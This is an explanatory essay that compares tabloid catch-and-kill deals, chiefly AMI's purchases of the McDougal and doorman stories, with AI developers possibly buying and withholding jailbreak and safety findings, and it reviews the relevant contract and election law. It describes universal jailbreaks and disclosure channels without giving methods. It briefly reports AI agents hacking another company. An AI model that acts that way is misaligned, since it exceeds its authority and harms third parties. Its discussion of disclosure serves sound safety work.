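# Catch and kill as a precedent for AI developers buying and withholding safety findings

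## What is catch and kill, and why compare it with reports about AI safety?

Catch and kill is a practice, best known from American tabloids, in which a publisher buys the exclusive rights to a damaging story in order not to publish it. The contract is the "catch", because it stops the source from giving the story to any other outlet, and the publisher then "kills" the story simply by not running it. The publisher is usually doing a favour to the person the story would hurt, and the source may sign believing that the story will be published.

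American Media, Inc. (AMI), which then owned the *National Enquirer*, made the best-documented deals. In August 2015 its chief executive agreed to watch for negative stories about Donald Trump during his presidential campaign. That autumn AMI paid a former Trump Tower doorman $30,000 for exclusive rights to a story about a child Trump had allegedly fathered out of wedlock, according to the *Statement of Facts* (People of the State of New York, 2023), which set out the Manhattan district attorney's case against Trump. The next summer AMI paid the model Karen McDougal $150,000 for her account of an alleged affair with him.

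### Hush money, dropped stories and ordinary exclusives

Hush money is payment for silence made by the person whom the information would damage, or on that person's behalf. In October 2016 Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen, used a shell company to wire $130,000 to the lawyer of Stormy Daniels, an adult film actress who said she had had a sexual encounter with Trump. No publisher bought her story, so nobody pretended it would be printed. Some writers also call hush money catch and kill. *What Is Catch and Kill Journalism?*, Leadingham's explainer for the Freedom Forum, includes it along with pressure on editors and even the purchase of rival news outlets. The narrower meaning is worth keeping, because a source who deals with a middleman may not know whose interest the contract serves.

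Editors also drop stories without buying anything. In December 2025 the editor-in-chief of CBS News, Bari Weiss, pulled a *60 Minutes* segment about people the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. According to Fortune (2026), Weiss argued that the segment did not sufficiently reflect the administration's viewpoint, while the correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that pulling it "was not an editorial decision, it was a political one." The segment aired a month later, PBS News reported in *CBS airs 60 Minutes report on Trump deportations that was suddenly pulled* (2026).

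In *Catch and Kill*, the law professor Leonard Niehoff (2019) asks how anyone could distinguish catch and kill from everyday editorial decisions like that one, which the US Constitution plainly protects. One practical difference is that a source who has signed with a tabloid has given up the chance to take the story elsewhere. Ronan Farrow was working for NBC on sexual assault allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein when, by his account, the network killed the story under outside pressure. But NBC had not bought the women's rights to their stories, so no sale stood in the way when Farrow took the reporting to *The New Yorker*.

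An ordinary exclusive can look the same on paper as a catch-and-kill deal, since in both the source takes money and promises to talk to nobody else. The difference is that the buyer of an exclusive intends to publish the story, as *The New York Times* did when it paid a wireless operator from the *Titanic* $1,000 for his in 1912.

### From tabloids to safety

Catch and kill can also suppress stories that aren't sex scandals. Dorf (2023), in *Should Catch-and-Kill Agreements Be Enforceable?*, imagines a truck driver who films his employer's staff dumping toxic chemicals in a river. He sells the exclusive rights to a local television station for $10,000. He doesn't know that the station's owner is a friend of his employer's chief executive, and the report never airs. The public isn't warned about its water, and the driver could be sued if he takes the video elsewhere.

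An AI developer could have similar reasons to want a warning kept quiet. In 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a single narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give output that its safeguards should block. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recounts the episode and adds two more motives. Developers like to boast that their models have withstood outside attack, and a written record of a known risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

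So there is a motive, and developers already pay outsiders for reports of this kind. Could a developer, or a firm acting as an intermediary between developers and researchers, buy control of a safety finding in order to keep the finding secret?

### What counts as a safety finding

A safety finding is any report that an AI system is flawed, has been misused or has caused harm. Flaws are the widest of these categories. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw can exist before anyone has been hurt and without anyone intending harm.

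Jailbreaks are one kind of flaw, and the most serious are universal, meaning they work across many kinds of harmful request. These are not rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

Misuse reports describe what people have done with a system, such as the report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. An incident is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) mentions one from 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

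Secrecy is easier to justify for some of these categories than for others. A working jailbreak is close to a set of instructions, so anyone who posts one before the developer has a fix also gives it to people who want to build weapons. An account of an incident can often leave such instructions out.

The finders are a mixed group:

- Independent researchers look for flaws on their own initiative. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, did this in October 2025, when he found a universal jailbreak in a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).
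- Bounty hunters look for flaws that a developer has offered to pay for.
- Third-party evaluators test models for developers, with or without pay, often before release. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave leads, does this for many of them.
- Employees see internal tests and incidents that may never be visible from outside.
- Ordinary users run into bad behaviour by accident.

A developer seeking to buy and withhold a safety finding would have most reason to approach an independent researcher. Employees usually owe their company confidentiality already, and evaluators may have agreed to it before they began testing. An independent researcher who has signed nothing can still choose where to take the finding.

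### How a finding reaches the public, when it does

When the process goes smoothly, the finder privately sends the developer a written description of what the model did and how to make it happen again. The developer's staff reproduce the problem, grade its severity and change the model or its safeguards. After the fix, the finder or the developer publishes an account, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker.

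Many findings don't get that far. Barton-Cooper emailed his jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for such reports, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A Google user can press a "thumbs-down" button under a harmful answer, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot describe the method that produced the answer.

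Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and three let the reporter stay anonymous. But the researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Sharing matters because one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. If the finder reports it to only one company, the others may never hear of it.

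Five terms describe the arrangements that govern a finding on its way:

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal specified information. Researchers who join OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks related to biological weapons sign one that covers their prompts and their findings.
- Exclusivity is a promise to deal with one buyer only. The Trump Tower doorman could not offer his story to a second newspaper after AMI had bought it.
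- An embargo is a period of secrecy that ends on a date or at an event such as a fix. The AI security firm HiddenLayer, under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, publishes details of a vulnerability after 45 days if the company responsible for the software does not respond.
- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
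- Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately, allowing limited time for a fix, and then publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has worked this way with software flaws since 1988, brokering fixes among the affected companies and then issuing public advisories.

### Four tests

The wording of a contract doesn't always show whether a deal is catch and kill. Dorf points out that the buyer can write the agreement as a standard NDA, and he doubts that the law could maintain a distinction between the two. The facts around the contract are a more useful guide. A deal counts as catch and kill if the finder gives up control of the finding in return for payment, the silence mainly benefits whoever the finding would embarrass, the buyer acquired the finding in order to hide it, and the secrecy lasts either permanently or until the finding no longer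 matters.

The party that signs a catch-and-kill deal may not be the one that ultimately pays for it. AMI's chief executive agreed to the McDougal deal on the understanding that Trump or his company would repay the money. If an AI developer paid a finder directly to withhold a safety finding, the payment would be closer to hush money, while a payment by a bounty platform or friendly investor on the developer's behalf would more closely resemble the tabloid arrangement. The public would be equally uninformed in both cases, but a finder who deals directly with the developer at least knows who is buying.

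Who benefits from secrecy can change over time. Keeping a jailbreak method secret protects both the public and the developer while the jailbreak still works. Once it is fixed, the public loses most of that benefit, and staying silent about the jailbreak's existence mainly protects the developer's reputation.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish from outside. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2021), AMI at first told the commission that it had paid McDougal for genuine content, and admitted only later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had never intended to publish her story. Without evidence of intent, buying information from its finder proves little. For example, the Zero Day Initiative, which Childs (2023), in *Adventures in Disclosure*, calls the world's largest bug bounty not tied to one vendor, buys reports from independent researchers worldwide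 and then discloses the bugs to push companies into producing a patch.

The silence in a catch-and-kill deal can be temporary. AMI came to believe that the doorman's story was false, and its chief executive wanted to release him from the contract, but Cohen told him to wait until after the election. AMI released both the doorman and McDougal after Trump won. Trump had also told Cohen to delay paying Daniels for as long as possible, because it would not matter if her story came out after the election, according to the *Statement of Facts*. It therefore helps to ask what the end date of an embargo on a safety finding depends on. An embargo that lifts when a fix is ready serves a different purpose from one that lifts after a product launch or a share sale. A missing end date is weaker evidence of catch and kill than one tied to a launch or sale. OpenAI's policy for bugs it finds in other organisations'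 software, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, leaves the timeline open by default, and OpenAI presents this as a courtesy to the developers who must write the fix.

### Has it happened with AI?

No public source appears to document a case that meets all four tests, in which an AI developer, or an intermediary acting for one, bought a safety finding from the outsider who made it in order to bury it.

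The comparison with the tabloids also seems to be new for AI, though critics of software bug bounties have come close to making it. In 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote a blog post about an investigation by the magazine CSO, titled *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*. A talk abstract on the same blog, *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), describes companies that accept reports only from researchers who agree to confidentiality, sometimes permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply this criticism to AI. They write that bounty programmes can effectively silence people who find jailbreaks, but they do not accuse any developer of buying a finding to hide it.

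Those AI bounties are still the closest current practice to catch and kill. The developer pays, it gains from the silence, and the NDA may have no end date. But there is no evidence that the developer means to bury the findings. A bounty has an obvious honest purpose, to find and fix jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave applaud both companies for inviting the tests at all. A developer that fixes the flaw but forbids any mention of it falls somewhere in between, because it has used the finding for safety but also kept the public from learning how often its safeguards fail.

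Another episode resembles catch and kill only in its result. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* relays a 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing its economic team's negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over the matter. If the account is accurate, OpenAI withheld research it already controlled, so it had no outside finder to pay.

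The lack of a documented case should not count for much, because these deals are secret by design and a finder who had sold a jailbreak on such terms would breach the contract by revealing it. According to the ABA Journal, McDougal signed with AMI in August 2016, and the public learned of the deal only when the Wall Street Journal revealed it days before the November election. Leadingham notes that the information eventually came out in all of his tabloid examples, but he could not have included a deal that stayed secret.

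## How did the tabloid deals work, step by step?

AMI's purchase of Karen McDougal's story is the best deal to follow because the company later admitted what it was for. In September 2018, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2018) agreed not to prosecute AMI over the payment. In return, AMI cooperated and accepted a written statement of facts as true. The public record also includes McDougal's contract, the complaint she filed when she sued to get out of the deal, and the trial testimony of David Pecker, who was AMI's chief executive when it made the deal.

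### Buying McDougal's story

In August 2015, Pecker met with Michael Cohen and at least one other member of the Trump campaign and promised to watch for damaging stories so that someone could buy them and keep them from appearing. AMI was well placed to do this because people with a celebrity story to sell already called the *National Enquirer*, and they had no reason to call the celebrity's lawyer first.

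In June 2016, McDougal's lawyer, Keith Davidson, contacted Dylan Howard, a senior AMI editor, about her story. Pecker and Howard told Cohen about it. Cohen urged them to buy it and promised that AMI would get its money back, so Howard began to negotiate. He interviewed McDougal in Los Angeles on June 20.

In Just Security's *Day 6 Transcript* (2024), Pecker testified that Cohen called him several times a day around then to ask for news. Cohen also asked him to talk over Signal, an encrypted app, because it left no paper trail. Then Trump called. Pecker advised him to buy the story, but Trump said he didn't buy stories because "it always gets out." AMI bought it instead. Tabloid publishers buy stories all the time, so AMI's name on a contract would raise fewer questions than Trump's.

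AMI told Cohen after the interview that it would acquire the story to prevent its publication, but it did not buy it immediately. McDougal (2018) says in *Complaint for Declaratory Relief Under California Code of Civil Procedure § 1060* that Davidson told her later that day that AMI wasn't interested. She opened talks with ABC News, which signed a confidentiality agreement and received some of her documents. AMI then came back with an offer. ABC was not going to pay her directly, so AMI didn't have to outbid anyone and only had to act before she gave the story away.

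Davidson sent her a proposed contract on August 5. When she replied that she needed more time to read it, he wrote back in capital letters that they had to finish so they could tell ABC she had chosen not to tell her story. She signed the next morning. AMI sent Davidson $150,000 on August 10, and his fee agreement entitled him to 45% of it.

A few weeks later Cohen asked to take over the rights to the story, and Pecker agreed to sell them for $125,000. AMI would keep the rest of the contract, which covered magazine work. A consultant for AMI arranged the transfer through an unconnected company and produced an invoice that falsely described the money as a flat fee for "advisory services". Pecker signed on September 30. In early October, before Cohen had paid, Pecker told him the deal was off and to tear up the agreement.

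By then Pecker had spent $180,000 on the McDougal and doorman stories, and he refused to buy a third, from Stormy Daniels. He said he did not want to deal with a porn star, and he worried about Walmart, the *Enquirer*'s biggest distributor, as the Guardian reported in *Embarrassing stories, and who pays?* (2024). So Cohen bought her silence himself.

At the end of November, after the election and the Wall Street Journal's report, AMI amended McDougal's contract to let her respond to "legitimate press inquiries" about Trump. The company then published articles by her and put her on the cover of *Muscle & Fitness Hers*. It later admitted that it did so partly to keep her from commenting on her story and the deal.

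The amendment let McDougal answer press inquiries but otherwise kept the ban on talking and the damages for breaking it. It also had publicists hired by American Media, Inc. (AMI) coordinate her answers in consultation with the company. On the day she sued, AMI said she had been free to answer the press since 2016 and called the suggestion that it had silenced her "completely without merit" (American Media, Inc., 2018). According to McDougal, AMI wrote her replies to *The New Yorker* for her, with the instruction "SEND THIS", and Pecker thanked her over lunch for her "loyalty". When the magazine returned to the subject in 2018, AMI's general counsel warned that any further disclosures would breach her contract.

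### What each clause did

The original contract, which AMI's lawyers filed with the FEC in 2018, is three pages long. McDougal sold her "Limited Life Story Rights", which covered any romantic, personal or physical relationship she had ever had with "any then-married man". The phrase covers her alleged affair with Trump, but the contract never mentions him, so anyone who came across it would not see his name.

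McDougal made two permanent promises of exclusivity. She could not grant the rights to anyone else, which shut out rival publishers. Except as required by law, she also could not write, post or give interviews about the subject without AMI's written consent, which stopped her from giving the story away for free. An ordinary newspaper exclusive can be much shorter because its value is in being first. Pecker testified that AMI's usual agreements with sources gave it exclusive rights for 90 or 120 days.

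The fifth paragraph of the contract freed AMI from any obligation to use the story in any medium, and the sixth gave AMI sole discretion over all decisions about the rights. Without these two paragraphs, McDougal might have argued that AMI broke the contract by not publishing the story. But honest publishers want the same freedom, since a story can turn out to be false, dull or legally risky after they have paid for it. So the two paragraphs made suppression possible but are not much evidence that anyone intended it.

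The contract also gave McDougal magazine work. AMI promised to put her on two covers within two years, and it acquired the right to run more than a hundred columns and posts under her name, written with a ghostwriter's help. Including this work helped AMI by making the deal more attractive to McDougal, who hoped to revive her career as a fitness model, and by giving her a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the company. It also gave AMI an innocent explanation for the payment.

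AMI used that explanation as soon as reporters asked. *National Enquirer Shielded Donald Trump From Playboy Model's Affair Allegation* (Palazzolo, Rothfeld and Alpert, 2016) quoted a company statement that the $150,000 had bought two years of columns and covers as well as exclusive life rights. The statement added that AMI had "not paid people to kill damaging stories about Mr. Trump." According to the Guardian, Pecker later testified that these terms were there to disguise the contract's real purpose. But the contract also bought real work, which made the payment for silence harder to recognise. AMI told the FEC that it had published about 25 columns and articles by or about McDougal, and that her *Muscle & Fitness Hers* issue was the magazine's best seller of 2017.

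The tenth paragraph of McDougal's contract let AMI transfer its rights to anyone, but McDougal could not transfer her obligations. Cohen could therefore buy the rights for $125,000 without her permission. A source who signs such a clause has no say over who owns the story after the first buyer.

The remaining clauses made it expensive for McDougal to break her silence. She would owe AMI $150,000 for any breach as liquidated damages, a sum the contract fixed in advance, and AMI could also pursue other remedies. After Davidson took his 45%, her share of the payment was $82,500, so a single interview could have cost her nearly twice what she had received. Disputes would go to confidential arbitration, and anyone taking the result to court had to try to keep the confidential documents sealed. If AMI breached the contract, she could claim money but could not cancel it.

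### The doorman's million-dollar penalty

The contract with Dino Sajudin, the former Trump Tower doorman, was at first much like an ordinary exclusive. Prosecutors had Pecker read it aloud at Trump's trial. In the version dated November 15, 2015, AMI would pay $30,000 when it published the story and would hold exclusive rights for three months afterward. In a handwritten line, AMI also promised not to name Sajudin in print. Comic Sands' *Former Trump Doorman Releases Catch and Kill Agreement About Alleged Housekeeper Affair* quotes a further clause under which AMI did not have to publish the story and would owe him nothing if it didn't.

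AMI then sent out reporters and hired a private investigator, and they concluded that the story was, in Pecker's words, "absolutely, 1,000 percent untrue". Even so, AMI amended the contract on December 17 to pay Sajudin within five days whether or not the story ran. The amendment also made AMI's exclusive rights permanent and required Sajudin to pay AMI $1 million if he disclosed the story or the terms of the deal. Asked why he would spend $30,000 on a false story, Pecker said that the campaign would have been very embarrassed if another outlet had got hold of it.

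The million dollars was Cohen's idea. The clause describes it as a reasonable estimate of AMI's losses "and not as a penalty", wording that lawyers use because courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties. But on the witness stand, Pecker called it a "million-dollar penalty" and "a lever" to make sure that Sajudin did not sell the story elsewhere. It is hard to see what AMI could have lost if Sajudin had talked, since the company thought the story was false and had no plan to print it. An internal invoice for the payment already read "Trump non-published story". Most of the harm would have fallen on Trump, who was not named as a party to the contract.

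A court might therefore have refused to award the full sum. But the clause could deter a doorman from calling a reporter without any court case, because he would have to weigh even a small chance of owing more than thirty times his fee. Sajudin's lawyer told CNN in August 2018 that Sajudin had been unable to discuss the story "due to a significant financial penalty" and that AMI had now freed him, The Daily Beast reported. Pecker dated the release much earlier. In the transcript from Just Security, he identifies an email of December 9, 2016, in which AMI's general counsel told Sajudin he could sell the story. If both men are right, Sajudin feared the penalty for some 20 months after AMI gave up its claim to the story.

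### Why a story can be worth more unpublished

Pecker testified that AMI usually paid sources between $250 and $5,000, and up to $10,000 for a story about a bigger celebrity. It paid Sajudin $30,000 and McDougal $150,000. McDougal's fee also covered magazine work, but AMI admitted paying her substantially more than it otherwise would have because Cohen had promised to reimburse it.

A publisher can sell extra copies by printing a scandal, but the subject of the story might lose a marriage, an endorsement contract or an election. If silence is worth more to the subject than the extra sales are to the publisher, the subject can pay the publisher more than the story would have earned in print, and both are better off.

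Pecker's testimony about the doorman shows how many sales a publisher might give up. He said the story, if true, would probably have been the *Enquirer*'s biggest sale since the death of Elvis Presley, but he would still have held it until after the election, as he had agreed with Cohen. In the first version of the Sajudin deal, AMI was therefore paying partly for a story Pecker might one day print. It was paying purely for silence only after the investigation failed to support the story.

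The subject of a story can repay the publisher with something other than cash. In 2003, AMI was negotiating for Arnold Schwarzenegger to become editor of two of its fitness magazines. Fox News' *Schwarzenegger Accuser Dealt With Tabloid* reports that on August 8, two days after he announced his run for governor of California, AMI signed a $20,000 confidentiality agreement with Gigi Goyette, who said she had once had a relationship with him. Her contract was two pages long and bound her "in perpetuity", according to a Los Angeles Times report reposted on the blog A Call To Action (2005).

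That November, two days before Schwarzenegger took office, AMI agreed to pay him at least $5 million over five years. AMI stood to gain a famous editor whose reputation was worth protecting. The dates fit that motive, but they don't show what Schwarzenegger knew about Goyette's contract. He gave up the magazine deal in July 2005, after newspapers revealed it.

A publisher that buries a story still owns it, and so has some power over the person the story is about. Sajudin's contract required him to hand over any relevant documents and photographs he had. McDougal spent two to three hours telling Howard about the alleged affair. AMI could in principle publish such material later, or sell it to someone who would. Jerry George, who worked at the *Enquirer* for 28 years, told BuzzFeed News that AMI had also caught and killed stories about Hollywood celebrities (*The National Enquirer's Publisher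 Gave Up A Lot Of Press Freedom*). He said the magazine kept contracts, source information and memos in safes at its offices in Los Angeles and New York.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog raised this worry about Schwarzenegger in *XXXtortion*. It called on California's legislature to investigate AMI's control over the governor, and asked how much leverage someone would have had over Bill Clinton by buying Monica Lewinsky's blue dress before prosecutors got it. The group was pressing for hearings, and its argument is about what a buyer would have the opportunity to do. AMI's admissions describe no threat against Trump, and a publisher that exposed a story it had buried would also reveal that it had buried it.

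Still, the power matters even if nobody makes a threat. AMI's statement of facts doesn't say why Cohen wanted the McDougal rights for himself, but one advantage was that Trump would no longer depend on Pecker's continued goodwill.

### What the sellers knew

News coverage often describes the sellers as having been tricked into believing their stories would be published. ABC7, a Los Angeles television station, reported that McDougal said she was duped into selling her story, and that AMI buried it. In 2016, the Journal's sources had told Palazzolo and colleagues that she expected it to be published.

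McDougal's own complaint contradicts this. According to the complaint, by the time AMI returned with its offer, Davidson had told her the company would buy the story "not to publish it", because Pecker was a close friend of Trump. She was already having doubts about going public, and the deal seemed to let her keep the affair private, make some money and revive her career, a hope the complaint calls naive. The complaint is one side's version of events, but her admission is more believable than the anonymous accounts because she was trying to have the contract declared void for fraud, and it would have helped her to say that AMI had promised to publish.

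She does say that AMI and Davidson deceived her about other things:

- Davidson was in contact with Cohen about her story while he was supposed to be representing her.
- AMI had passed on what she said in her interview to Trump's representatives.
- Davidson had claimed that $500,000 was waiting for her in an escrow account, and there was no such account.
- Howard and Davidson told her that AMI would have to run her columns, when the contract only gave it the right to.

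Davidson's spokesman denied that Davidson had failed McDougal, saying he had "zealously advocated for Ms. McDougal to accomplish her stated goals at that time," the ABA Journal reported. That fits with her complaint, at least on the question of publication, since by then one of her goals was to keep the story private.

There is less evidence about what the other two sellers expected. Goyette's contract was titled "Confidentiality Agreement", so Goyette is unlikely to have mistaken it for a publishing deal. Sajudin may have hoped for publication when he signed the first version of his contract. A month later, when AMI had not run his story, he accepted immediate payment and permanent silence, though the contract doesn't show whether anyone told him why it hadn't run. Neither case offers much support for the idea that catch and kill depends on a source who expects the story to be published.

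McDougal knew that AMI's chief executive was Trump's friend, but she did not know that Trump's lawyer had urged the purchase and promised to cover its cost. She therefore could not judge how badly her silence was wanted or what it was worth. Davidson had told her at the outset that her story was worth millions. She settled for $150,000, less his 45%, without knowing that she was in effect negotiating with a presidential campaign.

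## What did the law punish in the tabloid deals?

AMI's offence was making an illegal campaign contribution, because it was a corporation that spent money to help a federal candidate in coordination with his campaign. Neither prosecutors nor regulators punished it for buying stories and burying them. Donald Trump was convicted of falsifying business records about the payment to Stormy Daniels. If the same deals had protected a film star who was not running for office, prosecutors would have had little basis for a case.

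### AMI's unlawful contribution

In its September 2018 agreement with AMI, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York promised not to prosecute the company for contributing $25,000 or more to a presidential campaign. The contribution was AMI's payment to McDougal, which the company admitted making at the request of one or more members or agents of the campaign. AMI also admitted that it knew such spending was illegal for a corporation and that it never reported the payment to the FEC.

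The agreement imposed no fine. AMI had to write standards on federal election law for its executives and editors and train them every year. It also had to consult a lawyer about any payment for a story involving someone running for office. The agreement did not bar AMI from buying stories to shelve them, so AMI could have kept doing that for Hollywood celebrities without breaching it.

### The election commission and the value of silence

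Common Cause and other complainants had meanwhile filed complaints about the McDougal payment with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law through civil penalties. The FEC's legal analysis lists AMI's defences. The company said that it had paid for real magazine content and had a legitimate business purpose, and that nobody had shown any coordination with the campaign. It also argued that silence is not a "thing of value".

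That argument depended on the law's definition of a contribution as money or "anything of value" given to influence a federal election. If silence has no value in this sense, a publisher does not make a contribution to a candidate by withholding a story.

The commission based its finding on the money AMI had spent. Under the law, a payment made to influence a federal election is an "expenditure", and one coordinated with a candidate counts as a contribution to that candidate. AMI had paid $150,000 at the urging of Cohen, whom it believed to be an agent of the campaign. So the commission did not need to work out what McDougal's silence was worth to Trump. It also did not need to show that the payment had helped him, because the legal test is whether the spender meant to influence an election.

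AMI's other main defence was the press exemption. The definition of an expenditure excludes the cost of any news story, commentary or editorial that a news outlet distributes, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. Without a rule like this, a newspaper company could break the law by endorsing a candidate. AMI was an established publisher that no candidate owned. It argued that publishers have a right to decline to run stories, even after spending heavily on them.

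The commission rejected this defence because AMI had told federal prosecutors that it never intended to publish McDougal's story. The commission expressly declined to decide whether the exemption would have covered the deal without that admission. A publisher that suppressed a story for a candidate and made no such admission could therefore still try the same defence. AMI had relied on the defence in its filings of April and June 2018, before it signed the agreement with prosecutors.

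AMI's successor company, A360 Media, agreed in May 2021 to pay a civil penalty of $187,500, 1.25 times what AMI had paid McDougal. In the settlement with the Federal Election Commission (2021), the company agreed not to contest that the payment to McDougal was a prohibited corporate contribution. It did not admit that the violation was "knowing and willful", and it maintained that it had believed the First Amendment protected its decision not to publish.

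The Federal Election Commission's members agreed on little beyond the McDougal payment. *MUR #7324*, the case record, shows a 6–0 vote that there was reason to believe AMI and Pecker had broken the law by making it. A broader motion to also find reason to believe that Trump and his campaign had knowingly accepted illegal contributions failed 3–3. So did a motion to dismiss the allegations against Trump, his campaign and Cohen, and the allegations about AMI's payment to Sajudin. The FEC needs four votes to act, and it eventually closed the case. Each motion covered several people and claims, so the tallies don't show which parts the commissioners objected to.

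The FEC penalised the publisher but not the candidate who benefited, and took no further action against Pecker. Cohen had pleaded guilty to campaign finance crimes in federal court in 2018.

### The false records behind Trump's conviction

In May 2024, a Manhattan jury found Trump guilty of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. Cohen had paid Daniels $130,000, and Trump repaid him in instalments that the records described as payment for legal services. The charges did not cover buying Daniels's silence. They also did not cover AMI's deals with McDougal and Sajudin, which prosecutors presented as parts of a wider scheme to influence the election.

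In New York, falsifying a business record is normally a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony when done with intent to commit or conceal another crime. Prosecutors charged Trump with the felony, saying he had falsified the records to cover up an unlawful effort to help his 2016 campaign, so election law mattered to this case too.

Trump has denied wrongdoing. After he won the 2024 election, the court sentenced him to an unconditional discharge, which left the conviction in place but imposed no punishment. He has since fought the conviction in state and federal court.

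In the state appeal, heard on November 5, 2026, Trump's lawyers argued that the judge had given the jury flawed instructions, according to CBS News' *Trump's lawyers argue for his criminal conviction in "hush money" case to be overturned*. They also argued that the district attorney had intruded on federal jurisdiction by relying on election violations, according to Law360's *Trump's Hush Money Conviction Examined By Wary NY Panel*.

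Trump is trying to move the case from state to federal court so that he can argue that presidential immunity invalidates the verdict. His lawyers say prosecutors used evidence of official acts at trial, including testimony about conversations in the Oval Office. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein has denied the request three times, most recently in August 2026.

On November 23, a federal appeals court ruled that Judge Hellerstein was wrong to hold that a defendant can never move a state case to federal court after a conviction. It also rejected his finding that Trump lacked "good cause" for a second attempt, according to ABC News' *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026). The appeals court did not overturn the conviction, but it ordered the lower court to rule promptly on the move and asked for a halt to state proceedings in the meantime. Newsday's *Federal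 appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing hush money conviction* (2026) explains that another judge will have to decide because Hellerstein died in October, and that the state court may be indefinitely unable to rule on the appeal before it.

As of December 2026, the conviction stands and both challenges are unresolved. Neither challenge depends on whether it is legal to buy someone's silence, so even if Trump wins, the ruling is unlikely to change the law on contracts like McDougal's.

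### When courts refuse to enforce a promise of silence

AMI, not a court, released McDougal and Sajudin from their agreements. It released Sajudin after the 2016 election. In April 2018, a month after McDougal sued, it gave her back the rights to her story but kept a financial interest in case she sold it. Because AMI settled so quickly, no judge decided whether she had to keep her promise.

American courts generally enforce contracts, but they can refuse when enforcement would be contrary to public policy, meaning it would harm the public too much. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, judges should weigh the interest in enforcing a promise against the public policy reasons for not enforcing it. The law professor Alan Garfield examined how this test applies to agreements to keep quiet in his 1998 article *Promises of Silence*.

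Hoffman and Lampmann, in *Hushing Contracts*, searched a legal database for cases about public policy and NDAs, and read all 321 results. Most concerned trade secrets. They found one rule that all courts agree on: an NDA is void if it forbids someone to say what the law requires them to say.

A California court applied this rule to a school district that had accused a teacher, Picton, of raping students. Picton resigned in return for money and a mutual promise of confidentiality, then sued when the district reported the accusations to the state body that licenses teachers. He lost because the district had a legal duty to report them and could not sign that duty away.

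In another California case, by contrast, an appeals court held that a promise of secrecy did not violate public policy. A senior employee of San Bernardino County had resigned after an affair with the head of the sheriff's deputies' union, and the county released the news despite having promised not to. The county argued that the public had a right to know about misconduct by public employees, but no statute required it to disclose the affair.

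Danger to the public is a less reliable argument than a legal duty to speak. An Ohio court refused to enforce a settlement that hid a teacher's molestation of his pupils, after a school board member had warned his next school district. The judges cited no authority for this part of their decision and relied on the risk to children. But when a Connecticut hospital broke its agreement not to tell future employers that it had dismissed a nurse for serious medication errors, the judge upheld the agreement. The judge wrote that enforcing such promises would "inevitably" expose patients to physical harm, but deferred to a law the state legislature had already passed on the privacy of employment records.

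McDougal's story was about an affair, and that probably would not have been enough to free her from her contract. The first *Restatement of Contracts*, published in 1932, treated a bargain to hide discreditable facts as illegal, but Hoffman and Lampmann found no modern case in which a court had refused on those grounds to enforce a deal to keep an affair quiet. When the basketball player Michael Jordan challenged an alleged promise to pay a former lover $5 million for her silence, an Illinois appeals court said that such contracts might be unenforceable if they suppressed information about public safety, which his did not.

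McDougal's better argument would have been that the contract was itself part of an illegal campaign contribution. But AMI did not admit the facts supporting that argument until September 2018, five months after it had returned her story.

### Should courts refuse more often?

Hoffman and Lampmann think courts should generally refuse to enforce contracts that hide sexual misconduct, especially when an organisation created them. They base this on externalities, the costs a deal imposes on people outside it. The wrongdoer keeps his reputation and the victim gets paid, but the wrongdoer's next victim had no say in the deal and gets no warning.

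Their approach does not require proof that anyone tricked or pressured the signer. That matters for catch and kill because McDougal, by her own account, knew that AMI was buying her story in order not to publish it. The approach would also help a researcher who willingly sold a safety finding and later regretted it.

However, refusing to enforce a promise of silence does not ban paying for it, and people harmed by the secrecy usually cannot sue over the contract. Hoffman and Lampmann acknowledge that a buyer could get around the rule by paying in instalments, each due only after another month or two of silence. They still expect the rule to reduce the number of deals for silence, because instalments are more expensive to arrange and monitor than a single enforceable promise.

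*Speech, Silence, and Structure* (Gordon, 2019) argues that state courts should treat free expression as a public policy of their own, because the First Amendment restrains the government and generally does not reach private contracts. Gordon notes that for about a century, courts refused to enforce election bets because they thought such bets could corrupt the vote. He says they should likewise refuse to enforce NDAs between candidates and their alleged extramarital partners, because these NDAs deprive voters of information.

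That rule would cover a contract between Trump and Daniels but, as worded, not McDougal's contract, which was with AMI and did not name Trump. Voters lost the same kind of information in both cases, so a court that accepted Gordon's reasoning would have to disregard AMI's role as middleman.

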